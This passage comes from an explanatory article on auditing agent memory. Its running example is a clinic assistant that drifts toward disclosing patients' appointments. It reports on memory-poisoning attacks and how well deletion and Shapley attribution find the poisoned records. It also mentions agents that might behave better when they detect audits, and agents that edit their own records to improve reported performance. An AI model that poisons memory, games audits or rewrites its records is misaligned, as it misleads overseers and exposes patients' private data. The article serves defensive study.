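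Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran 20 probes and surrounded the agent's note with up to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated, routine developer conversations. Exposures rose with the amount of unrelated memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, and no agent pointed out the problem. These tests are closer to precedent-following than the office tests, because the agent repeats a procedure it recorded itself. They suggest that a long memory draws the agent's attention away from safety instructions and makes talk of passwords seem normal, but the tests don't separate these explanations.

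### How many probes an audit needs

Forty probes can reveal a large change but not a modest one. Suppose the assistant breaks the clinic's norm on 4 of 40 probes with its March store and on 8 of 40 with its June store, a rise from 0.10 to 0.20. If the two sets of runs are unpaired, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{40} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{40}} \approx 0.079.$$

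The rise is about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. A rise from 0.10 to 0.40 would be 3.3 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce.

Using the same probes with both stores lets the auditor look only at the answers that changed. Four changed answers that all got worse are stronger evidence than six that got worse and two that got better, although the rise is the same size. Even so, if each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. With unpaired runs, the clinic would need about 100 probes for this rise to equal two standard errors, and about 200 for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent threshold. Repeating each probe averages out some of the randomness in the model's text, but ten runs of one probe can't replace ten different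 probes, because all ten runs concern the same caller.

A twin with no memory is also an imperfect comparison, because it differs from the agent in both the amount and the content of the text it reads. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third condition, a neutral memory, which works much like a placebo in a drug trial. This matters because unrelated text alone made file-based agents less careful in the tests. The clinic could fill a neutral store, about as long as the real one, with records about opening hours and parking.

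An audit can also mislead if the model behaves better than usual when it detects signs of a test. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) warns that memory could help an agent learn when audits happen and what they contain.

### Checking records at retrieval

Probes measure an agent's general behaviour. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that tries to catch individual violations before the agent answers. It compares the people and details in a request with those in each retrieved record, considers the records' ages and similarity scores, and predicts whether the memories will cause a violation. If it predicts one, the system can remove the suspect records, answer without memory or ask for verification.

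The monitor caught 97.0 percent of violations in the medical practice and 98.4 percent in the registrar's office. Its F1 score, which combines this recall with the share of alarms that were right, was only 0.692 and 0.573. This implies that roughly 54 percent of its alarms were right in the first setting and 40 percent in the second. It still had a higher F1 score than monitors based on American rules for health and student records. But if the strict judge supplied the labels for this test too, some of the alarms that counted as right were probably false.

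This monitor is better suited to detecting leaks than to auditing precedents. A retrieved record about a different patient is a warning sign when the assistant might copy that patient's details into a reply. But a precedent is nearly always about someone else, so the March record could raise an alarm in June whether or not it was a good guide to the husband's request.

### Finding the records responsible

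Once an auditor knows that memory caused a decision, the obvious next step is to remove one record and have the agent decide again. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, score each record m by

$$h(y) - h(y_{-m}),$$

where h measures the harm in an answer, y is the original answer and y₋ₘ is the answer without the record. They tested this on agents with planted records. In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, a fifth of the store was poisoned and 70 percent of attacks succeeded. Removing the records that scored worst on the deletion test reduced this to 32 percent. When the researchers also took account of which records contradicted similar ones, no attacks succeeded.

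The method failed more often when the store held more poisoned records. With a quarter of the records poisoned, 60 percent of attacks still succeeded after the audit, and with half poisoned, 90 percent did. At these levels the poisoned records reinforced one another, so removing any one of them changed little.

#### Why overlapping records escape

Suppose the assistant's store contains two records of telling a husband the time of his wife's appointment, and either is enough to make it tell the next husband. If the auditor deletes either record alone, the assistant still answers because of the other, so both appear harmless. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any two harmful records that can substitute for each other. If having either or both lowers the quality of an answer by Δ, the deletion test measures an effect of zero for each.

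Their alternative is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. The auditor imagines adding the records one at a time in a random order and credits each with the change that happens when it arrives. Each of the two records comes before the other half the time, so each receives

$$\tfrac12(-\Delta) + \tfrac12(0) = -\frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

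Yang and colleagues planted false statements in the memory of an agent that answered questions about long conversations, then tested how well two methods identified the records that caused errors. When one planted record was enough to cause the error, deletion tests identified 68.3 percent of the harmful records. When two records contained the same information, deletion tests identified only 12.3 percent. Shapley values, estimated from 16 random orders, identified 83.2 percent in both situations. The agent retrieved only five records, plus the planted ones in some cases, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each extra record. The tests were about facts, so they don't show how well the method would work on norms.

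In a store that has drifted, many records may share responsibility for the change. With r interchangeable records, each is assigned −Δ/r, so if a hundred similar disclosures support the December norm, each accounts for 1 percent of the change. The manager would learn more by removing records in groups, such as every disclosure that nobody has reviewed. She could also find when the answer changed by testing the store as it was halfway through the year, then repeatedly halving the interval that contains the change. If the answer changed only once, about nine tests would locate the change among 300 decisions.

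#### Removing the decision but keeping the facts

Deleting a whole record removes its facts along with its decision. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite a suspect record to remove any harmful instruction and keep the harmless facts. It then restores the agent to its state just before it acted and runs it twice, once with each version of the record, using the same tools and random seed. The manager could similarly keep the mother's note in the March record and remove the statement that the assistant gave out the time. If the assistant then refused to give the time to a caller it had previously told, the old decision had probably been influencing it.

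Such a test needs one extra run per retrieved record, and each run has to continue to the end of the task. Pan and colleagues consider this too slow for live use, so they do the tests in advance and train a smaller model to predict the results.

An auditor sometimes needs experiments as well as ordinary logs. According to *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), logs can't determine each record's contribution if every run retrieves the same number of records. Suppose a model predicts each decision by adding the contributions of exactly five records to a baseline. Adding one point to every record's contribution and subtracting five from the baseline leaves all the predictions unchanged. To determine the contributions, the auditor has to vary how many records the agent sees.

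The experiments still depend on good logs of what the system retrieved. Tan and colleagues warn that without them, an audit may attribute a value change to the wrong records. As in the tests for drift, the assistant's own explanation can't replace these logs.

### When the record is about something else

A model's choice can depend on past conduct that has nothing to do with the decision, so an auditor who checks only earlier disclosures could miss the cause of a new one. *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) introduces MoralLedger, a benchmark for measuring this effect.

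In each prompt, the researchers told the model that it was a person such as Alex, mentioned something Alex had done the week before and offered three choices. In one example, a utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all of it, half of it or nothing. The earlier deed is good, bad or neutral and is unrelated to the credit. The researchers combined 360 deeds, which people had rated, with 120 choices, and varied which letter stood for which option to cancel out any preference for a letter. They measured how likely each model was to choose the most moral option. The table shows the differences in percentage points on the test set, with 95 percent intervals in the last column.

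| Model | Good deed compared with neutral | Bad deed compared with neutral | Good deed compared with bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 | −5.6 | 15.4 (6.8 to 24.6) |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 | −2.2 | 5.3 (0.9 to 10.2) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 | −1.9 | 5.2 (2.4 to 8.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 | −1.0 | 5.1 (1.6 to 9.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 | 4.3 (−2.0 to 11.4) |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.5) |
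| Ministral 8B | +1.8 | +0.9 | 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1) |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) |

The difference in effect between a good and a bad deed was statistically significant in five of the eight models. Good deeds had most of the influence, and the effect of a bad deed compared with a neutral one was not significant in any model. Attributing the good deed to someone other than Alex weakened its effect in four models, but in three models another person's good deed still made a moral choice more likely.

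La Cava and Tagarelli also looked for a trace of the deed inside each model. They took the activations x at one point in the prompt and averaged the difference between good and neutral histories:

$$d = \text{mean}\,\big(x_{\text{good}} - x_{\text{neutral}}\big).$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. On new examples, the models' positions along it ranked good histories above neutral ones with scores from 0.585 to 0.936, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then gave the models neutral histories and changed the activations directly. Adding the direction, at a tenth of the activations' typical size, raised the probability of the most moral choice by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16.4 points.

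An auditor with access to a model's weights could look for such a trace, but finding one wouldn't prove that the deed affected the decision. In OLMo 2 7B, the direction scored 0.681 on new examples, but a good deed raised the probability of the most moral choice by only 0.9 points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

These deeds were narrated, and the model hadn't done them or stored or retrieved records of them. Because it was playing Alex, some of the effect may come from staying in character. The models were also small. The study doesn't show that the clinic's assistant would treat callers differently after retrieving a record of its own kindness to someone else, but it is a reason to include a few unrelated records in a deletion test.

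### Rules for governing the store

DeChant proposes four rules for agents' memories of events. People should be able to read the records, and to add or delete them. The memory should be separable from the rest of the system, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit its records. Without the last rule, an agent rewarded for its reported performance might improve the report by changing its record of what it did. A folder of text files can satisfy the first three rules, but many current agents break the fourth because they revise their own notes.

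Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a compromise called the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework, or SSGM. The system keeps an append-only log, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones, alongside a working memory that the agent can update. Before an update ΔM takes effect, software checks it against a protected core of facts and accepts it only if

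$$\Delta M \wedge M_{\text{core}} \not\models \bot,$$

which means that the update and the core don't contradict each other. At retrieval, a second check removes records that are out of date or that the person asking has no right to see. From time to time, the system also corrects the working memory against the log.

Lam and colleagues argue that this keeps errors from accumulating. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then T rewrites can add up to Tε. Correcting the memory every N rewrites limits the error to about Nε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. They assume that each correction works, which is the difficult part, and they haven't tested the framework.

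A log also protects facts better than norms. If a lesson had lost the mother's note, the log could restore it. But the log would also contain accurate records of every unreviewed disclosure up to December, and a lesson rebuilt from those could restate the December norm. The contradiction check wouldn't have stopped the October disclosure to the carer either, unless the core included a rule that only listed contacts with permission may be told appointment times. Someone at the clinic has to write that rule or approve cases that establish it.

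A person could also review each lesson before the assistant uses it. *ConMem* (2026) describes an automatic test that could prepare for this review. Much like Tang and colleagues' procedure, it tries a proposed memory in cases where it should help, where it is irrelevant and where using it would be risky. The manager would probably notice a problem with the lesson about family members sooner by reading the assistant's answer to an unlisted husband than by reading the lesson itself.

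#### What the rules cost

An append-only log keeps patients' information for as long as the log exists, and every audit snapshot is another copy. DeChant recognises some tension between protecting memories from changes and letting users delete them. The clinic can partly resolve it by letting staff, but not the assistant, delete records. The log is then no longer permanent, however, and a deletion may destroy evidence that an auditor needs. Removing names while keeping the factors and the decision would help, although in a small clinic the factors alone might identify a patient.

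Anyone deleting a record also has to check the later records that depend on it, as they would after an attack. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) found that models with memory failed to delete information on request, even when they claimed to have forgotten it. Ohrimenko's system therefore tracks which later messages depend on the ones it removes. If the mother wanted the clinic to forget the March exchange, the clinic would also have to check the lesson about family members.

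Strict checks can also block legitimate changes. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their framework would slow agents down and might stop them from adapting. If the protected core records that the mother allows her daughter to know about her appointments, and the mother later sends a message withdrawing permission, the software could reject the message as a contradiction. To accept it, the software would have to recognise that she is entitled to change that permission.

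Review would also take the manager 25 hours a year if she spent five minutes on each of 300 decisions, and she would have to judge the probes for each audit as well. She could save some of that time by reviewing a decision only when the assistant is first about to use it as a precedent, since many records will never come up again. But the caller would then have to wait for her answer, which could come too late for a daughter arranging transport for the next morning.
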